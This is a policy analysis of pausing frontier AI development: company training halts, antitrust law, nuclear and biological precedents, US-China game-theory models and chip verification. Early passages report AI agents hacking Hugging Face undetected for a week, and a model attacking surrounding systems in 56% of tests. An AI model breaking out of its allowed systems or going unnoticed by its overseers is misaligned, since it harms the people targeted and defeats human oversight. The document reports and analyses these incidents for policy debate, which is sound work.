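OpenAI had another reason to pause besides the breach. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) explains that OpenAI's own rules committed it to pausing development at that threshold. The episode is some evidence that a company will keep to a limit it set in advance, at least when that means pausing for weeks rather than years.

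Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products all continued. OpenAI itself called this "pacing", which fits better than "pause".

The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the halt did. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute of the work it monitors. If that applied to all of OpenAI's work, it would be equivalent to losing a little under a month of lead by IFP's figures, about twice the length of the training pause. OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack surrounding systems when given very hard hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The company credits several long-running projects for the improvement, so it is unclear how much the halt contributed. Safety problems also continued. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI stopped the rollout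 of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised concerns.

Outsiders examined the break-in more closely than the halt. The security firm CrowdStrike helped to check what the agents had done, according to OpenAI (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened. This matters for any pause that relies on companies' own reports, because a company can't report activity it hasn't noticed.

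Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, was also holding back. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 during the same period, though the model still trailed the leading American models in hacking. By late October, GPT-6 Astra was near the top of Epoch's index. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi judged that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the quarter when both companies paused.

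So a leading company can stop some training for two weeks and keep its lead. But two weeks is only 8% of a six-month lead, and published estimates of China's lag differ by months. Even a complete two-week halt by every American company would be too small to detect in those estimates. According to DIGIT, Altman said, "We believe the entire field will have to coordinate," and added that OpenAI would act unilaterally in the meantime.

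### Anthropic's delay and Google's releases

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. It told investors first. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes an October filing in which Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect its model weights from theft, and warned that such pauses could cost it revenue and leave it behind competitors.

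In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* quotes him as promising to extend it if the company is "not satisfied" with its progress by January. Smaller research projects continue. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, has fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

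Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and it now waits 14 days before using a new model for research on later ones. It stopped general releases after Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which went on sale on 9 November.

Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last of them ranks first on a coding index. In September a Google manager, Logan Kilpatrick, had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google must have trained most or all of the Gemini 4 models before Anthropic disclosed its delay, so their release does not show that Google took advantage of it. A late start to pretraining affects products months later, so any loss to Anthropic will appear in 2027.

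Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also about a quarter of a six-month lead over China, but Anthropic's delay shortens the national lead by much less than that because Google and OpenAI are still training models. This is the main reason company cases are a poor guide to a national pause, which would leave no other American developer to keep the country ahead.

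Outsiders can do little to check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The 14-day rule is also hard to check, since Anthropic decides which research is exempt as safety work. The post's author does believe that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. METR staff worked inside the company from August to October, so outside evaluators could in principle confirm a start date or inspect records of which jobs used a new model.

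The author also suspects a commercial motive, because the delay was presented as a risk before Anthropic's shares went on sale and as safety leadership afterwards. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but this is weak evidence of what investors think of restraint, because funds that track a major index had to buy the stock that day. Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos until June had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months.

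Amodei hopes that rivals will copy good practices, partly because job candidates favour the companies that have them. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators, but a competitor gives up far less by copying that policy than by copying a delay. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI also asked all frontier companies to pledge never to build a superintelligence they could not control, but it proposed no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

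### How antitrust law limits joint action

A company may delay its own model, but companies that agree to delay theirs together may break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts generally treat a plain agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its motive. A promise by the leading AI companies to train nothing stronger for six months would look much like such an agreement. Customers who proved that it harmed them could claim three times their losses.

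Safety is a weak defence to a claim under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competing on price, and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that danger, because the act requires courts to judge an agreement by its effect on competition. Common testing standards would stand a better chance than a joint halt, since a court could find that the standards help customers compare products.

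Experience gives antitrust regulators some reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors to hold back. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back devices that reduce pollution. The companies settled that year without admitting to a conspiracy. A group of AI companies could likewise present an agreement as caution when it mainly spared them the cost of competing.

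Antitrust law is an obstacle to a private pact between companies, but it would not prevent a pause that Congress ordered or one that the United States agreed with China. Companies may lobby together for a law, and they do not conspire by obeying one. Informal approval from officials does not protect a private agreement, as the Supreme Court held against a group of oil companies in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940). The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, though it is uncertain whether a halt to AI training would qualify.

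### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a request to confine the work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency.

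Encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, but saw no immediate danger. The discovery is separate from the papers Anthropic published on 30 November, which concern newer methods. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi explains that the papers' main result applies only to keys far larger than anyone uses.

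It is unclear whether any research stopped. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security and begun adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), their statement appears to confirm that the testing continues. IRIB News, the Iranian state broadcaster, cites American and British newspapers as reporting that OpenAI told researchers to stop such work outside limited teams. Both accounts could be true if the testing continues within those teams.

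The companies' statement relies on an argument by Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), she favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The weaknesses were always in the mathematics, so a Chinese model of similar ability could find them too.

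Events that week support her view that finding weaknesses early is valuable. The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*, and urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027, years earlier than previously planned. Google and Mozilla said they would move away from P-256, a widely used cryptographic method.

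The argument is weaker once defenders know enough to start replacing a cryptographic method. Replacing it takes years, and further research into breaking it creates more secrets for spies to steal in the meantime. Rivals can learn even from the public warning that there is something to find, which may be why the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both sides have interests of their own, since the NSA would like to keep a code-breaking method to itself and the companies want to keep testing their models.

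The episode is a limited precedent for a national pause. The government approached two companies about one subject, and both could keep training models that will be better at mathematics in general. Preventing that improvement would require stopping the training itself.

### The nuclear test moratorium

Rival states have halted work on a dangerous technology before, without inspectors to check compliance. In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva on a test ban and stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated. The Soviet Union held its last tests before the pause on 1 and 3 November, just after the talks opened. There were no known nuclear tests by any of the three for almost 34 months after that.

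The governments that stopped testing nuclear weapons had each made their own promise and signed no agreement. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the West did. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet government later cited the French tests as a reason to start testing again.

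The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first bomb on 1 September. It exploded more than 50 others by early November, including the largest ever, at about 50 megatons. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design that bomb, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told the weapons scientists in July that testing would resume. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed almost eight months to restart tests in the atmosphere.

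In a broadcast on 2 March 1962, President Kennedy resolved "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium" on nuclear tests. He said that top scientists would not stay focused on preparing for tests that might never happen, and that laboratories could not stay on standby until another country broke an agreement. AI companies should find waiting easier, because their chips can serve customers during a pause and their researchers can work on safety with much the same tools they would use after a restart.

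The moratorium also left room for argument about what counted as a test. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes 35 experiments that Los Alamos carried out in 1960 and 1961 to check that weapons would not go off by accident. The largest had a nuclear yield equivalent to less than half a pound of TNT, and the American government decided that the experiments did not break the moratorium. An AI pause would need a similar line between small experiments and forbidden training. OpenAI and Anthropic continued smaller-scale work during their halts, and many improvements begin with such research.

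An AI pause would differ from the nuclear test moratorium in two ways. A large nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is easy to detect from abroad, whereas a training run is not. The United States knew at once that the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961, but it might not know if China broke an AI pause. A few months' head start could also matter more in AI, if each advance speeds up the next. In 1961 both superpowers already had enough weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet tests did not change that. Within two years they had signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

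### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon went beyond a moratorium and permanently renounced biological weapons, limiting American research to defence. The army had destroyed its stocks by early 1973. Jonathan Tucker, in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), attributes the decision partly to doubts about the weapons' military value and to a wish to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap means of mass killing. The United States could give up biological weapons because it kept its nuclear weapons.

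The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It banned developing and stockpiling such weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) dates the larger second phase from 1972 to 1992. Much of it operated under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Matthew Meselson and colleagues, settled the matter by showing that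 the victims had been in a narrow band downwind of the site. By then defectors had revealed the wider programme, and President Yeltsin had acknowledged it in 1992.

The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention went unproven for well over a decade. It is the strongest historical support for the fear that a rival would cheat on an AI pause, and one reason later nuclear treaties relied on inspection. It does not show that American restraint caused the cheating, since the Soviet programme had begun in the 1920s. American restraint also failed to reassure Moscow. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon had ended the American programme and assumed that the Americans had hidden their work better. A Chinese government that could not check an American pause might also assume that the work was continuing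 in secret.

The United States lost little by keeping its promise not to make germ weapons, because it did not need them to deter a Soviet attack. A pause in frontier AI would require it to give up something it values much more, with uses throughout the economy as well as in war. An AI programme might be harder to hide, though. Biopreparat, the Soviet germ weapons programme, could work in what looked like ordinary drug factories, while frontier training takes thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity.

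## Would the United States and China both gain from pausing together?

The United States and China would probably both gain from a joint pause if they thought the harm from losing control of AI would be several times greater than the benefit of winning the race, and if each could be sure the other had stopped. Neither government yet acts as though it believes this. American officials say they can't pause because China won't, or that they don't need to because they are ahead. Beijing treats American talk of slowing down as an attempt to hold China back.

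### The original race model

The formal argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the chance that its AI works safely. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

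Each team trims its care until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the added risk. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, the chance of disaster is:

risk = 1 − μ / (e × n)

Here n is the number of teams, e is how hostile they are to each other, and μ is the range of skill, which determines how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. The risk is zero if μ is at least e × n. With μ at 1, two teams that are bitter enemies (e = 1) face a 50% risk, and five face an 80% risk. If two teams are only half as hostile (e = 0.5), the risk is zero.

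In this model, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two enemies can see each other's skill, because a leader with a close rival takes more chances. That complicates a pause, because inspectors would show each country how close the other was. But inspectors could also confirm that the other had stopped, a benefit the model leaves out because it gives neither side the option to stop. It also treats a disaster as no worse than the victory of a bitter enemy. Later models change both assumptions.

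### Prisoner's dilemma or trust problem?

People who think a joint pause is hopeless usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust problem, each side would hold back if it were sure that the other would too. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, show that the same contest can be either game. It is a prisoner's dilemma when:

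(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

A is the value of developing AGI first, and B is the value of coming second. A careful country has a chance x of beating one that races, and c is the harm both suffer if either races. The left side is what a country gains by racing against a careful rival.

Suppose coming first is worth 10 points, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country has a 25% chance of coming first against a racing one. Before counting the danger, a country with a careful rival then gains 2 points by racing instead of being careful too. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the American result and the second is the Chinese one. If the danger lowers each country's result by 1 point, they face a prisoner's dilemma.

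| Danger costs 1 point | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| United States races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

The United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 5 points each, although they would have got 6 each by pausing together. If the danger takes away 4 points, these incentives change.

| Danger costs 4 points | China holds back | China races |
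|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States would now lose 2 points by racing against a careful China, so it has no reason to break a deal that China is keeping. But if it expects China to race, it will race too. The outcome is stable if both countries hold back or if both race, meaning that neither can do better by changing its choice alone. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

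In this model, holding back means developing AI more carefully, so someone still builds AGI.

 

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, defines a pause as nobody building superintelligence. If a disaster would be k times as bad as winning would be good, a joint pause is stable once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 / (1 + k). This threshold is 50% if k is 1, 10% if k is 9, and 1% if k is 99. It doesn't depend on how bad losing to the rival would be, because a country can't lose the race if its rival has really stopped. The fear of losing matters again as soon as a country doubts that its rival has stopped.

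*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) also argues that the race is a trust problem, because racing is worthwhile only if superintelligence would overpower every other military, and a system that powerful would make racing dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival might attack before the leader finished, and losing control of the system would be catastrophic. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it the means to seize power at home.

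In their own example, a country could still choose to race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% risk of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse their choice.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the gloomier conclusion that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work. In its model, two countries race even though both expect to lose by racing, because each expects to lose more by coming second. A promise to pause doesn't change what each side stands to gain. That reasoning is right for a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust problem a promise can be enough if the other side has good reason to believe it.

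### A model with four outcomes

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when each kind of game arises. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, C, is measured against the value of a safe win, which counts as 1. It can be much larger than 1.
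- Uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about what building superintelligence would take.

A country that races and wins accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe, while a country that pauses accepts none. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the risk of extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers in one large survey put the chance of a disaster as bad as extinction at 10% or more. These surveys asked about advanced AI in general, not about two countries racing.

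The model has four outcomes. Both countries race if C is low, and both pause if it is very high. At values in between, they may face a trust problem, or the leader may pause while the follower races.

Take two evenly matched countries with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. The speed gained by racing, B, is the 15% risk divided by σ, or 1.5. This raises the chance of winning against a paused rival from 50% to 82%. A country will pause alongside a paused rival if:

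C ≥ W / 0.15 × (1 − e^(−B)) × r − 1

Here r is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. With r at 50%, the threshold is about 1.6. A country will pause even though its rival is racing if:

C ≥ 0.85 × W / 0.15 × (e^B − 1) × r − 1

That threshold is about 8.9. The two countries therefore race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and pause if it is more than 8.9 times as bad. Between those values they have a trust problem, because each does better by pausing only if the other pauses too. For example, if losing control is 3 times as bad as winning is good, each country can expect 0.50 from a joint pause and 0.33 from racing alone. If both race, each expects to lose 0.03, but a country that paused alone would expect to lose 0.19. Two countries that distrust each other would therefore keep racing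 at a loss, much as *Strategic Preemption* predicts.

The same formulas give the outcomes when one country is ahead. The columns show the leader's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice.

| Cost of losing control | 50% (no leader) | 73% | 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Trust problem | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 3 | Trust problem | Trust problem | Leader pauses, follower races |
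| 5 | Trust problem | Both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. When the leader has an 88% chance of winning safely and the follower has 12%, the follower joins a pause only if the cost exceeds 3.6, because racing against a paused leader would raise its chance to 38%.

### How far to trust the result

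The thresholds change with the assumptions, but not drastically. For evenly matched countries, lowering the assumed risk of racing from 15% to 5% raises the first threshold from 1.6 to 2.9. If a lead were not decisive and the loser still got 30% of the value of a safe win, the threshold would fall to 0.8.

A more generous assumption is that a pause removes all risk while leaving each country its chance of eventually winning. If a pause only halved the risk, the same reasoning would put the threshold at about 2.3. The case for a joint pause still holds then, but it depends on the pause making the later technology safer rather than only delaying it.

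Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Members of the institute also commented on drafts, though a Flemish public fund paid for the research. Anyone can check the formulas, so the link to the institute matters more for the inputs and for the paper's claim that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. The paper supports that claim with open letters, opinion polls and the founding of safety institutes, but this evidence is mostly from Western countries and from before 2026. Trump has since called such fears a hoax.

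The model also has only two players. Several companies in each country are now near the frontier, and in Armstrong's version extra competitors usually increase the danger. Treating each country as one player is reasonable for a pause imposed by law, because governments could bind their own companies. But Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that domestic politics also influences what a government does. An American president facing an election may care more about the next two years than about a risk that could take longer to arrive.

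Real governments would also choose again and again, which can help them cooperate. Each can threaten to resume racing if the other cheats. Abraham and colleagues model this with rounds of investment, each of which might produce AGI. In their simplest version, with a fixed strategy, holding back is stable if:

(1 − p) / p × [(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c] < benefit of holding back − benefit of racing

Here p is the chance that a round passes without AGI, and the benefits are what each country gets before AGI arrives, while its rival holds back. In the first table above, the bracket equals 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, careful development must bring only 0.11 points more per round than racing for a deal to hold. If the chance is 50%, it must bring a full point more. A deal is therefore easier to keep while AGI still seems distant than when countries fear it is close.

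The assumption that both governments see the same danger is the hardest to defend. Suppose that in the evenly matched case Washington rates the harm from losing control at 5 and Beijing rates it at 1. Beijing then races whatever Washington does. Washington would pause if Beijing did, but it won't pause alone, so Beijing's lower estimate is enough to make both race.

Governments may also disagree about who is ahead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that nobody can count AI capability like missiles. They argue that a race could bring war or a loss of control even if the United States were winning, and that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Dung also worked on the Roussel paper, so the two papers are not independent.

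Even if a joint pause benefits both countries, either may gain more by secretly breaking it. In Gan's model of this situation, a deal holds only if the two sides can afford enough monitoring to prevent secret advances.

### What China says about pacing

Beijing's public response to American proposals has been hostile. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He called on all parties to develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

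Two days later, the newspaper went further in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which quoted Chinese experts who argued that both the American companies asking for a slowdown and the officials refusing one wanted to contain China. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said of the companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," which is the incentive in a prisoner's dilemma. Global Times chooses experts who fit the official line, but their complaint has some basis, because Amodei's plan combines pacing with tighter controls on chips for China.

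Chinese academics have made a more detailed case. In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), published after Anthropic's June proposal, Fudan University researchers doubt that anyone could verify a pause and note that the company had just filed to sell shares. They also cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to help the NSA use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. To a Chinese reader, a company that helps American spies hack is a poor advocate of mutual restraint. The researchers conclude that no state is inclined to limit its own capabilities. American officials similarly say that China won't limit its own.

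Chinese leaders do talk about losing control of AI. In July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must keep AI "always under human control" and build systems for early warning and emergency response. He also strongly supported open-source AI. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* suggests that these positions are consistent from Beijing's point of view, because Beijing treats AI as a normal technology, like the internet, which a country should spread widely while keeping it secure. It also suggests that Beijing might change its mind quickly after a frightening incident, as the White House did.

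In late August China's state broadcaster, CCTV, set out two principles for talks with Washington. The talks should separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States should prove its rules bind its own companies before asking China to restrict anything. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the United States has largely met the second, since it had already restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. The think tank, which is critical of Trump, also argues that Beijing has a selfish reason to negotiate. An AI that caused chaos across China would threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the party probably thinks such a system is most likely to come from an American laboratory.

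### The talks of September and November

Before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to discuss pacing in their planned AI dialogue. It proposed an emergency line for AI, an agreed definition of a serious threat, a working group on pacing, open publication of safety research and a joint statement by the presidents.

The summit produced something close to the first of these. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two sides agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November. Trump also ruled out a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. He put the American lead at one to two years, at least twice what most measurements show.

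The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two governments described the result differently. Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua report cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent described a narrower but firmer agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

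Bessent's version would extend an earlier promise. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time China had said so, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Neither account of the Shenzhen talks mentions slowing the development of frontier models, and Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition.

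The two governments have agreed on human control and crisis channels but not on a pause, and there is a good reason for the difference. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* observes that a country benefits from keeping humans in charge of its weapons whatever its rival does, since a system that starts a war by mistake endangers its owner first. A pause benefits a country only if its rival pauses too. Agreement on the easier subjects is therefore weak evidence that a pause is achievable, though the new channel could help each side learn how the other sees the danger.

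### Which game fits the record?

Bessent argues that the United States can't pause because China won't. That could be a trust problem, in which the United States would stop if China did, or a prisoner's dilemma, in which it would race even if China stopped. He hasn't said which he means, and China hasn't tested him by offering to stop.

Trump's position fits neither case, because a leader who expects to win and sees little danger would rather have both countries race than both pause. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this a deadlock. Assurances about China's behaviour wouldn't change such a leader's mind, because he doesn't want a joint pause. If Beijing does regard AI as a normal technology, it has little reason to want one either.

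The record therefore fits the case in the models where both countries continue because at least one of them underestimates the harm from losing control. In that case, better inspections would not produce a pause unless the governments first became more worried. The Center for American Progress suggests giving Chinese officials a technical briefing on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and letting them ask questions. The United States would give up little by doing this, and it would address the belief that matters most in the models. But the governments' private views may differ from their public ones, since both have reasons to sound unworried while bargaining.

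### Do chip controls help or hinder a deal?

Amodei hopes that a larger American lead would make China more willing to negotiate. In the Roussel model, a larger lead has the opposite effect on the follower unless the cost of losing control is high. But the model leaves out bargaining. Washington could offer to relax its chip export controls in return for a pause, and Beijing might accept to get the chips even if it cared little about the danger.

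The November summit gives some support to the idea that chip controls give Washington leverage. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on 16 November, and two days later Xi broke with nearly five decades of precedent to greet Trump at the airport. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says Beijing needs to stop the "spiral" of new controls and sees Trump as its best hope. But China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures that week, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. Beijing was bargaining over chips and minerals, and there is no sign that it offered to slow its AI companies.

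Export controls also give China a reason to rely less on American chips. The Australian Institute of International Affairs points to the advanced chips that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made for a Huawei phone within a year of the United States tightening its restrictions. Beijing has even discouraged purchases of the H200 chips that Washington allows. Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind, so American leverage may last for some time, but Beijing seems willing to sacrifice a lot to escape it.

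US export controls also add to the suspicion that slowing AI development is meant to contain China. Xi complained to Biden about the controls in 2024, but at the same meeting he agreed to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control, which suggests the controls don't prevent narrow agreements. A pause would be a much bigger concession for China, because it would hold Chinese companies in second place while the restrictions that helped to keep them there stayed in force.

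Chip controls are useful in a negotiation only if the United States is willing to trade some of them away. Amodei and Bessent both want to keep the controls, which currently probably lower China's willingness to pause more than they raise American leverage. Offering to ease them might change that, but easing them would also give China more computing power that it could use to break the agreement.

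## How long could an agreed pause be enforced?

Nobody can say with confidence how long the United States and China could enforce an agreed pause. In Gan's model, the pause holds for about 19 months. But Gan chose several of the inputs, and assuming a Chinese research speed that better fits China's compute cuts the time to eight months. Inspectors could start counting chips in declared data centres almost at once, but they can't yet prove what those chips are computing, and they would probably miss small hidden sites.

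### What inspectors would check

The most detailed proposal for a pause with inspections is Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two countries strike a deal in 2029, let AI improve at an agreed pace until it equals the best human experts in 2035, and then pause until 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the writing, explains how each country would check the other.

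1. Both countries establish where all existing AI chips are. Most sit in data centres too large to hide, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC lead to the rest.
2. The owners move the chips to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country make sure that monitoring equipment is in place and working.
3. Auditors in the chip factories check that every new chip goes to one of these sites.

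By the plan's estimates, this method would find 98.5% of existing chips, and the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox report an initial cost of several billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

A country could cheat by misusing chips in an inspected data centre, diverting new chips before they reached one, or using old chips it never declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares how eight proposals for AI agreements deal with these three methods. The proposals focus on inspected data centres, although undeclared chips are the hardest problem.

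New chips are easier to control. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only three companies make the fast memory those chips need, so inspectors would have few factories to watch. Governments could halt production if they lost track of it.

Old chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million (78%) of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Plan A's figure of 98.5% therefore depends on governments opening private sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest but still leave about a million untraced.

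Satellites can find large data centres. One with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A government that disguised a site might hide 10,000 chips, and possibly 100,000.

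### Which tools exist

Inspectors with access could immediately count chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspection as relatively established. A newer idea is to ask owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which they can't do if they have secretly passed them on. The United States could try these methods while enforcing its export controls, and an AI agreement could adopt the ones that worked.

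Counting chips doesn't show what they are computing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 tools by how ready they are for use and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed.

| Tool | What it would show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Declared chips are still in place | Usable now |
| Satellite images | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Usable now |
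| Software that recognises training from power and network use | Whether chips are training a model | 95% accurate with cooperative owners, untested against cheats |
| Recorders on a data centre's network cables | Whether declared work accounts for the traffic | Design only |
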